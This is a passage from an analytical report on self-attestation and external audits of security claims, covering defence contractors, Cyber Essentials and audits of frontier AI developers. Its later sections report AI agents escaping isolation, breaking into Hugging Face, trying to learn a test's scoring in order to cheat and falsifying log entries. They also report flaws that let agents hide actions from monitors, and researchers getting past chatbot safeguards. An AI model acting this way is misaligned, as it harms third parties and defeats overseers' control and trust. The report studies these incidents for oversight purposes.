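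Finally, an attestation leaves a dated record. If a company tells the government that it meets all 110 requirements and an assessor later finds that it doesn't, lawyers can use that record as evidence. This has happened, and it is the main reason to take self-attestation seriously.

### How much a signature tells a buyer

Suppose a buyer asks 100 AI vendors whether they limit who can copy model weights. In this invented example, 60 of them do, and all 60 attest to it. Of the 40 that don't, 28 (70%) attest to it anyway. The buyer now has 88 signed statements, 60 of them true, so its confidence that any one of those 88 vendors has the control should be 60/88, or 68%.

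The buyer could have been 60% confident in a randomly chosen vendor before collecting any forms, and collecting them raised that confidence by only eight percentage points, to 68%.

The result depends heavily on how many vendors without the control sign anyway. The buyer's confidence would rise to 94% if only 10% of them did, but it would stay at 60% if all of them did, making the form worthless as evidence. Asking the same vendor again in a different questionnaire doesn't help either, because a company that is wrong on one form will usually be wrong on the next.

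The refusals are more informative. In this example, the 12 vendors that don't sign all lack the control, so the buyer knows which ones to examine. This only works if vendors can realistically decline and face consequences if they do. Under the US software scheme, a supplier that couldn't attest to some practices could list them, explain what it did to reduce the risk and submit a plan for fixing them, while the agency asked for an extension or waiver. That was sensible, because a supplier with no honest way to say "not yet" will be tempted to sign.

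### Washington drops its form

On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the earlier rules "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they had put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs from suppliers and may still use the form.

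The memo contains no figures for the burden or the benefit. "Unproven" seems fair, although CISA had published the final form less than two years earlier. "Burdensome" is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 3 hours and 20 minutes. The most likely explanation is that careful companies spent far longer checking their practices before anyone would sign. If so, self-attestation takes very little time only when the company doesn't check, which is also when the signature is least reliable.

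Vought also argued that no single method suits every agency. An agency that runs a nuclear laboratory should ask for more than one that runs a museum, but agencies could already add their own requirements to the common form as an addendum, so they could have that flexibility and keep the common minimum. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts an "ad hoc approach" that will create more uncertainty for vendors. A company that sells to 20 agencies could now face 20 sets of questions or none, and in either case the form no longer works as a security baseline for federal software.

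### Defence contractors who scored themselves

The US Defense Department, now called the Department of War, has longer experience with self-assessment. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must follow the NIST document SP 800-171. They score themselves against it on a scale from −203 to 110 and report the result in a government database. In several cases, someone else later examined the same company.

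| Contractor | Score it reported | What came to light later | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGZONE | 110 | Government assessors scored it −170 | $507,144 |
| MORSECORP | 104 | A consultant scored it −142 | $4.6 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 98 | The score allegedly described a "fictitious" environment | $875,000 |

These figures come from Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*, a law firm's review of recent cases. LOGZONE's case is the most striking. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) reports that the company gave itself the perfect score in October 2021 and that the government assessed it in February 2024. Some of the 280-point difference could reflect changes between those dates, but neglect alone doesn't usually lower a company's score that much on a 313-point scale.

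The cases show that a self-reported score can be wrong by most of the scale and stay on file for years. They can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, since a contractor whose score was accurate would never have appeared in a settlement.

CMMC was supposed to deal with this. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reports that the department expected about 37% of all its contractors to need Level 2, the tier for contractors with this kind of information. It expected 35% of all contractors to need an outside assessment every three years and only 2% to be allowed to assess themselves. The department had therefore decided that self-assessment was not enough for about 19 out of 20 contractors at that level.

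The rollout began with self-assessments on 10 November 2025, and the Cloud Security Alliance said outside assessments would start to become mandatory on 10 November 2026. That timetable is now in doubt. Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) reported that the department decided in the summer to pause and review the outside-assessment part of the programme. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reported that the department was re-evaluating parts of CMMC.

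While the pause lasts, many contractors will continue to attest to their own compliance, with more at stake. Tevora's *CMMC Compliance Deadlines in 2026*, a consultancy's guide, explains that contractors previously had only to report a score, even an imperfect one. Now a senior official has to affirm that the company has fully implemented the required controls. That statement is clearer for a court to judge, but it also gives a company that scores 90 out of 110 more reason to overstate its compliance.

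### What a false statement can cost

The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the US government. In a cybersecurity case, the false claim is usually an invoice for work under a contract that requires certain protections, sent by a company that knows it lacks them. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to check. The government doesn't have to show that a breach occurred.

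The largest settlement of this kind came in November 2026, when two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, reported that they did not admit liability. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) sets out the allegations. ILC's own consultants had told it that dozens of controls were missing. It kept sensitive files with a cloud provider without making sure the provider met the government's requirements. ILC Astrospace had not posted a score, which should have made it ineligible for new defence contracts. Any contracting officer could have discovered the missing score by checking the database.

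ILC's former director of security brought the case, saying he had raised the problems internally and the company did nothing. He will receive $2.35 million, or 18% of the settlement. By Arnold & Porter's count, whistleblowers brought the cases behind 11 of the 17 settlements under the Justice Department's cyber-fraud initiative. One of them, a former Honeywell employee, will get about $376,000 from a $2 million settlement announced in September 2026. The Act gives a company's security staff, who can see what outsiders can't, a financial reason to speak up.

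LOGZONE is one of the exceptions, because the evidence in the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* comes from the government's own assessment. That settlement, too, resolved allegations without a finding of liability.

Whether these sums deter anyone depends on the chance of discovery. Half of ILC's payment was restitution, so it paid twice what the government had lost, which Shumaker describes as typical. If a company gains as much from a false attestation as the government loses, then at double damages lying is profitable on average unless the chance of discovery is above 50%, which it probably isn't. But if a company saved only $1 million by skipping the controls and had to pay $13 million when caught, it would lose money on average even if the chance of discovery were only 8%. The Act therefore deters companies from skipping cheap controls on a large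 contract more than from skipping expensive controls on a small one.

Companies that disclose their own failures pay less to settle. Aero Turbine, an Air Force contractor, and its private-equity owner did so and settled for $1.75 million, reportedly about 1.5 times the government's loss. A discount from 2 times the loss to 1.5 is not very generous. A company that cared only about the payment would disclose only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 75%. In practice, a company would also worry about legal fees, its reputation and the damages that build up with each new invoice.

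The Act has limits that matter for AI. It covers claims on government money, so it would apply to an AI developer that broke a security requirement in a federal contract, but not to the same developer's assurances to a bank. It is also slow, as LOGZONE scored itself in 2021 and didn't settle until 2026. A fine can compensate a customer that overpaid for a service, but it can't recover stolen model weights.

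### Cyber Essentials and its insurance figures

The British Cyber Essentials scheme offers self-assessment and outside testing for the same five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. For the basic certificate, an outside certifier reviews the company's answers and documents but doesn't test its systems. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the company's equipment. Both certificates last a year. The UK government counted 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates in the 12 months to June 2025.

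The controls themselves seem to work. Pye Tait Consulting cites two studies by Such and colleagues. In the first, from 2015, the controls dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet. Without the controls, none was dealt with. The second study looked at 20 small and medium-sized businesses in 2019 and found a weaker effect. The controls fully dealt with 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly with another 29%. Both studies measure how well the controls work when they are in place, so they don't establish how many companies that attest to having the controls actually have them.

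In the 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK minister said the government could now "prove" that the scheme worked, because certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. A government press release repeated the figure in 2026, with the words "proving it works". An earlier version of the statistic, based on 2022 claims, was 80%.

The NCSC, the British cyber security agency, says the data come from the provider of the free insurance bundled with the certificate. The 80% figure compares certified organisations with others that held the same policy, which is better than comparing them with everyone. But it doesn't prove that certification caused the difference, because organisations choose whether to get certified, and careful ones are more likely to.

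An invented example shows how much selection could matter. Suppose that careful companies claim at a rate of 1% a year and careless ones at 10%, and that the certificate has no effect on either. If 95% of certified companies are careful but only 20% of the others are, certified companies will claim at a rate of 1.45% and the others at 8.2%, a difference of 82%. These assumptions are rather extreme, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the published percentages don't show how much of it has another cause.

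The official evaluation gives some reason to think that selection matters. Pye Tait Consulting asked certified organisations how far they would have put each control in place anyway, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. The evaluators suggest that these organisations may have been more security-minded to begin with, or may overestimate what they would have done. Neither explanation helps the scheme's case. Certification changed little if the organisations are right, and if they are wrong, it is hard to put much weight on their other answers, including the finding that 82% were confident the controls had improved their protection.

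The evaluators admit other problems with the survey. It reached 606 current and former users, mainly through the companies that had certified them, so the sample was not random. A separate survey covered 516 organisations that had never been certified, but the evaluators could not match the two groups in detail. The minister also said that organisations which require certification from their suppliers "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". This claim may rest on other data, but in the evaluation published the same day, only 8% of users had noticed a fall in incidents since they began using the scheme to manage their suppliers, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

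None of the headline figures separates the basic certificate from Plus, so they can't show what the outside test adds. The insurer could answer much of that question by comparing claims from the two groups, adjusting for company size and industry, and looking at companies before and after they moved from one certificate to the other.

Among users, 48% say they save time on their own checks when a potential supplier has the basic certificate, and 59% say so when it has Plus, the tested version. Buyers evidently trust Plus somewhat more.

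### STAR for AI: publishing the answers

The closest AI equivalent to these schemes is the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. According to *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company at Level 1 fills in a questionnaire about how its AI service implements the AI Controls Matrix, with no outside audit. The answers go on the registry, which gives customers, competitors and former employees a chance to spot a false one. The US software form had no such public check built in.

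A company can also submit its answers to a system called Valid-AI-ted, which adds a badge to its listing. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) describes how the system uses language models to score answers and suggest improvements. This could catch answers that are vague, incomplete or off-topic, but not a clear, complete answer that is untrue, because the system checks only the questionnaire and not the company's servers. A vendor could also have a language model write the answers, and would probably score well. Buyers should take the badge to mean that the form is well filled in, so "validated" is an unfortunate word for it.

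Level 2, which began in November 2025, adds an outside assessment. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, a company can build on certification to ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001, or on a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service provider's controls. The company must still complete the questionnaire. This arrangement is sensible because the company's detailed claims give the outside assessor something to test.

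It is too early to say whether Level 1 entries are accurate. One way to find out would be to pick 50 at random, with the companies' consent, and test five answers from each.

### Lies, mistakes and loose wording

A vendor can sign a false attestation without lying, though buyers tend to talk as if all false attestations were lies. In the earlier example, 28 vendors signed without having the control. Suppose 4 of them lied, 10 honestly believed they had it, and 14 relied on wording loose enough to cover whatever they were doing. This split is invented, like the example itself, but it shows what each remedy can achieve.

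| What the buyer changes | Vendors that still sign without the control | Confidence in a vendor that signs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | 68% |
| Penalties stop every lie | 24 | 71% |
| Required evidence corrects every mistake | 18 | 77% |
| Precise wording removes every loose claim | 14 | 81% |
| Required evidence and precise wording together | 4 | 94% |

Penalties, whistleblower rewards and surprise inspections deter lying, but they do much less to prevent honest mistakes, because a company that believes its own statement doesn't expect to be punished for it. Such mistakes are easy to make. One large employer told Pye Tait Consulting that it found out through the Cyber Essentials process that 500 to 600 of its machines were at the end of their supported life. Among 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001 certificates but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic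 controls. An AI developer could just as easily forget a copy of its weights made for a test.

An attestation form can reduce mistakes by making the signer check the facts. It could require the number of accounts that can copy the weights, the date someone last extracted the list of those accounts from the storage system, and that person's name. This takes a few hours more than a signature alone. It would also make lying harder, since a liar would have to invent specific facts that a colleague could contradict.

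Fines can't fix vague wording. If a company promises to track its components "to the greatest extent feasible" and does very little, it may have decided that very little was feasible, so its statement isn't clearly false. The requirement itself has to include a number, a date or a named system. It also has to specify which systems the attestation covers. Georgia Tech allegedly reported a score of 98 for an environment that matched none of its actual contract systems.

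It is often impossible to tell afterwards which of the three happened. The Justice Department alleged that LOGZONE acted knowingly, but the company settled without a finding of liability. A score of 110 could have come from deceit or from somebody who ticked every box without understanding the questions. The difference matters less to a buyer deciding whether to trust the next vendor's form than it does to a court.

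### When a signature is enough

Self-attestation is enough when anyone can check the claim. For example, anyone can see whether a company has published a policy on vulnerability reports, as CISA's pledge calls for, so an auditor would add nothing.

Self-attestation is also reasonable when a false statement would do limited, repairable damage. For example, a small company that builds a scheduling assistant on another developer's model might sign a statement that its staff use multifactor login and install updates within 14 days. The statement is specific, and the signer can easily check it. The customer can ask for a screenshot or a log extract, and can leave if the answer is unsatisfactory. Requiring a full audit from such a company would mostly favour larger competitors that can afford one.

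For riskier claims, a signature can still be enough if somebody is likely to discover a false claim and penalize the company. With neither checks nor a penalty, a signed form is just a pledge. Random checks are one way to catch false claims. If a buyer's assessors visit one in ten suppliers a year, a supplier has a 27% chance of a visit over three years. Even if the assessors never missed anything, the penalty would have to be about 3.7 times the gain from cheating to deter it, well above the usual double damages. A smaller penalty might be enough if whistleblowers were also protected and well paid.

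The weights of a frontier model fail nearly all of these tests. Customers can't see who has access to them, nobody can undo a theft, and many of the people a theft harmed would have no contract with the developer to enforce. Developers should still have to sign a precise statement about their weights, because an auditor can test it and a court can refer to it. But customers shouldn't rely on the statement until an outsider has tested it.

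## How an external audit of an AI company works

An external auditor examines a company's claim and gives an opinion on whether it is true. Suppose a frontier developer tells customers that no single employee can copy the weights of its frontier models out of its systems. To check this, an auditor must establish what the claim covers, get access to the evidence, test the controls, hear the company's objections and publish findings that customers can use. A January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues describes how this process should work for frontier AI. Accountants and security testers have followed most of the steps for decades, but nobody had carried out the full process at an AI developer when the paper was published.

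### Scope and criteria

Almost every word in the developer's claim could mean less than it seems to. "Employee" may leave out contractors and the cloud provider's administrators. "Frontier models" may leave out last year's model, versions saved partway through training, or a copy adapted for one customer. "Our systems" may or may not include a partner's data centre. The auditor and the company settle these points and the dates the audit covers in a contract before the work starts.

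An audit is easiest to pass when its scope is narrow, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something worrying. The auditor should also list in the final report what the audit left out and why, including anything the company refused to show.

The criteria determine what counts as a pass, but there is not yet an agreed set detailed enough for frontier AI. For the weights claim, an auditor could adapt RAND's SL3, which calls for several people to approve sensitive operations, into a test that the company fails if one person acting alone can export any model in scope. The auditor should write this test down before looking at the evidence, because an auditor who has already learned that four people can each export weights alone may think of reasons why four is acceptable.

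### Access

For this claim, the auditor needs the list of accounts and their permissions, the logs of past copies, the network rules, the record of exceptions, and time with the engineers who move weights. The auditor doesn't need the weights, which makes this audit less risky for the company than a test of what its model can do.

Audit evidence is sensitive. For example, an attacker could use a list of people who can copy the weights to decide whom to bribe. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from company mergers, where a small "clean team" reads confidential papers in an isolated room. Auditors can work on the company's premises, use monitored devices that the company issues, and divide the material so that no one person sees all of it. If the company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do.

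### Testing the controls

Comparing accounts with an approved list finds people who shouldn't have access. The insider claim is mostly about people with legitimate access, so the auditor also has to test whether the second approval works. One way is to have an engineer with legitimate access try to export a dummy file as large as the real weights. The auditor checks whether the engineer can approve the request from a second account, whether the emergency procedure skips the approval, and whether anyone responds if an alert goes off at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

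Interviews can reveal practices that would not show up in tests or policy documents. An engineer might mention that, before a deadline, colleagues copy half-trained models to a shared disk because the approved route is slow.

The auditor also has to consider who controls the evidence. A storage administrator who stole the weights could have edited the log afterwards, and an honest company could then hand over the false log without knowing it. The auditor should therefore take the logs from a system that storage administrators can't change.

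### Corrections, report and repairs

The company then sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors. It might show that an account the auditor flagged was disabled in March. Brundage and colleagues want these exchanges to happen at fixed points and on the record, so that readers can see what the company disputed and how the auditor responded. The company may also review the report for secrets and ask the auditor to remove them. METR (2026), writing about its evaluation of an OpenAI model, called such a review "very reasonable" when its purpose is to prevent accidental leaks.

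The auditor's report should cover the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and reasoning, and recommended fixes. The board and senior executives get the full version. The public may get only a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. For the weights claim, a useful public conclusion might read: "Between March and May, no single account could export any of the nine models in scope. Two accounts could at the start, and we retested both after the company fixed them."

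A review can end before anyone tests the company's fixes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week exercise in the summer of 2026 by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit evaluators. They found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

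### Expiry

A conclusion about access could be wrong the day after publication if the company opens a new data centre or gives an outside contractor the same rights as its own staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. Security practices and governance might need a thorough review once or twice a year, with an extra one after a major release or an incident. Software can monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously. For the claim about model weights, it could count the accounts that can export a model and alert the auditor whenever the number rises.

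### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much confidence an audit gives depends on how much the auditor can examine and how much they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. The readiness column gives their judgment as of January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
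| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface; some documents; written statements from the company | Tests for dangerous capabilities; interviews with key staff | Glaring gaps and basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | Feasible, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs; decision and incident records; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Negligence, cherry-picked results, basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
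| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The whole organisation, including physical sites at short notice | Checks on hardware; several separate audit teams; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Possibly late 2027 |

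The dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon, and Brundage and colleagues call both dates uncertain. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such audits, which may make them optimistic about how soon the levels will be ready.

For the weights claim, AAL-1 adds little to self-attestation. The auditor reads the access policy, talks to a few people and largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which the auditor could expect to find a basic security failure, such as an approval step that doesn't work, so a customer worried about insiders shouldn't accept less.

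AAL-2 still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. That is a problem when auditing protections against insiders, because the company could cooperate fully while one dishonest administrator hides the evidence. The auditor can guard against this by taking logs from separate systems, but ruling it out would take something closer to AAL-3. Even then, someone might carry the weights out on a USB stick, which Brundage and colleagues give as an example of a small, hard-to-detect act with large consequences.

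They want every frontier developer to reach at least AAL-1, and the leading companies to aim for AAL-2 soon. These targets are reasonable for audits that cover every kind of risk, but AAL-2 would be a better minimum for audits that cover only the security of model weights.

### When a true finding misleads

An auditor can be right about everything in the sample and still mislead customers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, which means treating one part, or a simplified picture, as enough to judge the whole. They describe four forms, and the claim about weights could involve any of them. The examples about weights below are invented.

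*Portfolio blindness* means looking only at the most visible system. For example, an auditor might confirm that no one person can export the flagship model, but not check a slightly weaker model that the company adapted for a customer. Any of six administrators at the customer's data centre can copy that model.

*Configuration drift* means that the system changes after the test, or that the tested system differs from the one in daily use. For example, the company passes in April. In May, an engineer suspends the export limit for a weekend to move files to new servers, then forgets to restore it. The April finding was correct, but by June it is out of date.

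Controls that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. Suppose exporting a model's weights requires two approvals, and an automatic backup job can read every file because backups require it. If one engineer can change where the backups go, that engineer can send the weights anywhere without approval. An auditor who tested the approval system and the backup system separately would pass both.

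The last form, *boundary mismatch*, matters most to customers because they usually see only the product. A developer may protect its public service well, with strong logins and careful monitoring for abuse, while leaving its training servers and research code exposed. Whoever steals the weights can run the model without the public service's protections. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen.

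Their remedy is to audit the company as a whole, including its models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Nobody can inspect everything, so the auditor should also say what has to be true for the tested parts to represent the rest. It is more honest to write "We tested three of eleven storage sites, which the company says use identical settings" than "the company's storage is secure", and the added detail helps the next auditor decide where to look.

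### What outsiders examined in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few got early or deeper access under confidential contracts. Most of the work measured what models can do and, increasingly, whether they tend to deceive. Few evaluators examined the company itself, and most assessments were one-off.

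The British and American government institutes tested models before release, sometimes with access to a model's written reasoning or to internal documents. But when METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models were behaving better or just learning to evade the monitoring system, it said that a traditional pre-release test could not establish this without deep access to internal systems.

METR had also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, a review that Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits. In early 2026, METR went further with a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a month and draws on each company's most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that AI agents inside these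 companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without human knowledge. This is partly a security finding, because agents with access to a company's systems are a kind of insider.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, tested publicly available AI products without telling the companies. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in under 12 hours of testing each. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests covered only one point in time, had too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't be used to rank the products. The tests were good evidence that the safeguards could fail, but they didn't measure how often.

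In November 2026, OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company as "embedded assessors", following a promise its chief executive made in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

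Unlike these reviewers, an outside body that certifies a company to ISO/IEC 27001, or an accountant who writes a SOC 2 report, examines the company's own security, but only within a stated scope.

| Outside review | What it examined | Did it test the company's own security? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by the UK and US institutes | Models before release | Mainly the model |
| METR's pilot at four developers | Internal models and how companies monitor them | Partly, for AI agents |
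| METR and Redwood's summer exercise at OpenAI | The system that monitors agents | Yes, one control |
| GAO's covert tests | Safeguards in public products | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Alignment, training and monitoring | Partly, for AI agents |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report | Security controls within a stated scope | Yes |

None of the AI-specific reviews, as publicly described, tested which people can copy the weights. A certificate might cover this if its scope includes the servers that hold the weights, and penetration testers hired by the company may check it, but customers would have to ask. The gap is strange because information security is the only one of the four kinds of risk in Brundage and colleagues' comparison that company policies, the California and New York laws and the EU's code of practice all fully cover. Evaluators have spent much more effort on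 what models can do, perhaps because that is what they know how to test and what companies let them see.

Reviews of models are still useful for security. If reviewers find that a model can break out of a test environment, the developer needs stronger containment.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The reviews that followed an attack in July 2026 show what outsiders can learn quickly and what they miss. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents a test of hacking skills. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. But according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

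Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist investigated at OpenAI's offices. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The reviewers took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they would cover and could redact anything non-public. They agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The reviewers could interview researchers and ask for data, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved.

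The reviewers were originally due to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. For the first two visits, they worked from about 285 agent records that OpenAI had picked out for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records from a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. The reviewers say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their account. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a weaker report, and readers couldn't have known how much it lacked.

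The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. To check whether their records were complete, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked in the records for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Auditors can use this kind of check at least for activity that leaves a trace in two places.

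The reviewers were less sure about the integrity of the records. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified some entries. All the cases the reviewers found were small and obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse most of it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The reviewers noticed no deception in the analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught it. Using a model under investigation to analyse the evidence would normally undermine an audit, but the reviewers couldn't have covered so much material in the time without AI help.

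The reviewers learned a lot about what the agents did, but almost nothing about whether OpenAI could stop it from happening again. Their investigation left out the subjects a security auditor would ask about first: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. It also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI published its own report at the same time, but the reviewers didn't see it beforehand or check its claims.

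OpenAI's comments on the draft also went beyond factual errors, and the reviewers edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. Some of these edits may have improved the text, but a company's suggestions about emphasis are harder to judge than its factual corrections. The reviewers did state that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers got no such assurance about the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public received a broad summary, and that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

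The attack is also a real example of an unsafe system built from safe parts. OpenAI ran its agents in separate enclosures and gave them a shared internal service for fetching software. Both arrangements are ordinary, but the agents used the shared service to communicate with one another. An auditor who checked only that the enclosures were separate might have passed the system.

### Letting auditors in creates risks

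Outside auditors often want to test a model under conditions like those in July. Even at AAL-1, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, to find out what the model could do if the filters failed. At AAL-2, auditors could remove every safeguard. If someone then sets up the test environment badly, the model may reach a company that never agreed to take part.

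OpenAI ran the July test itself, but a similar failure could happen in a test that an outsider runs. An audit contract should therefore name who is responsible for isolating the test, who checks the isolation beforehand, who can stop the run, and who warns any third party affected. The auditor should also try to reach the internet from the test environment before putting a model in it. Testing the weights claim doesn't require these precautions, because it uses a dummy file, which can't attack other systems.

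The other danger is that auditors learn company secrets. A thief could try to steal these from the auditor, and AI companies also fear that evaluators will take them to rivals. For the summer review, METR and Redwood sent only one researcher each. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building.

Precautions like these can limit what an auditor finds. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that some safety researchers think OpenAI gives its embedded assessors too little access. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with employees not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist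 for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

An audit of insider threats would be less effective if the auditor could not read Slack messages or could reach employees only through the company. Engineers are likely to use Slack to ask colleagues to send them files directly, and an employee worried about a careless team may not want to go through the company first. A compromise might be to let the auditor choose employees at random and search messages for a few agreed terms on a company machine.

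Better tools may eventually reduce the conflict. Brundage and colleagues mention a test with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which special hardware let both sides run an evaluation without exposing their secrets to each other. So far this has worked only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. A *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical way to prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, could one day let a company prove that it is running the model an auditor examined, but the method still takes too much computing power to use at scale.

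### Cost, secrecy and speed

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The AI analysis alone in the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, so an audit with that much data to read could easily exceed the lower estimates. But $1 million is about 1.3% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and a frontier developer can afford that to protect its main asset. Cost is a much stronger objection for a small company that builds on someone else's model, but Brundage and colleagues' proposal covers only frontier developers.

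Companies also object that outsiders would see their secrets. They already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers under strict terms, so the objection is a better argument for controlling auditors' access than for refusing it. The objection is more persuasive against publishing the full report, at least until the company has fixed the problems the auditor found. Customers can reasonably accept a short summary instead if the auditor confirms that it is fair and says whether the company removed anything important.

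The hardest objection to answer is that audits lag behind the systems they assess. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. When the public heard about the results on 22 October, the summary described the monitoring as it had been at least three months earlier.

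Auditors can publish basic facts early and answer harder questions later. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an AI incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. Continuous monitoring can cover some of the time between audits, but only for things that software can measure.

This problem affects security audits less than it affects tests of models. A new model may behave quite differently from the last one, so its evaluators have to start again. But an auditor who tested the rule on export approvals in spring can test it again in autumn with the same dummy file.

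## Whether auditors can be relied on

An outside auditor can test controls that customers never see, but the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. The best experiment on this arrangement took place in Indian factories. The auditors the factories hired were so lenient that the regulator could learn very little from a pass. When someone else chose the auditors, paid them and checked their work, most of the false passes disappeared.

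### The client chooses the auditor

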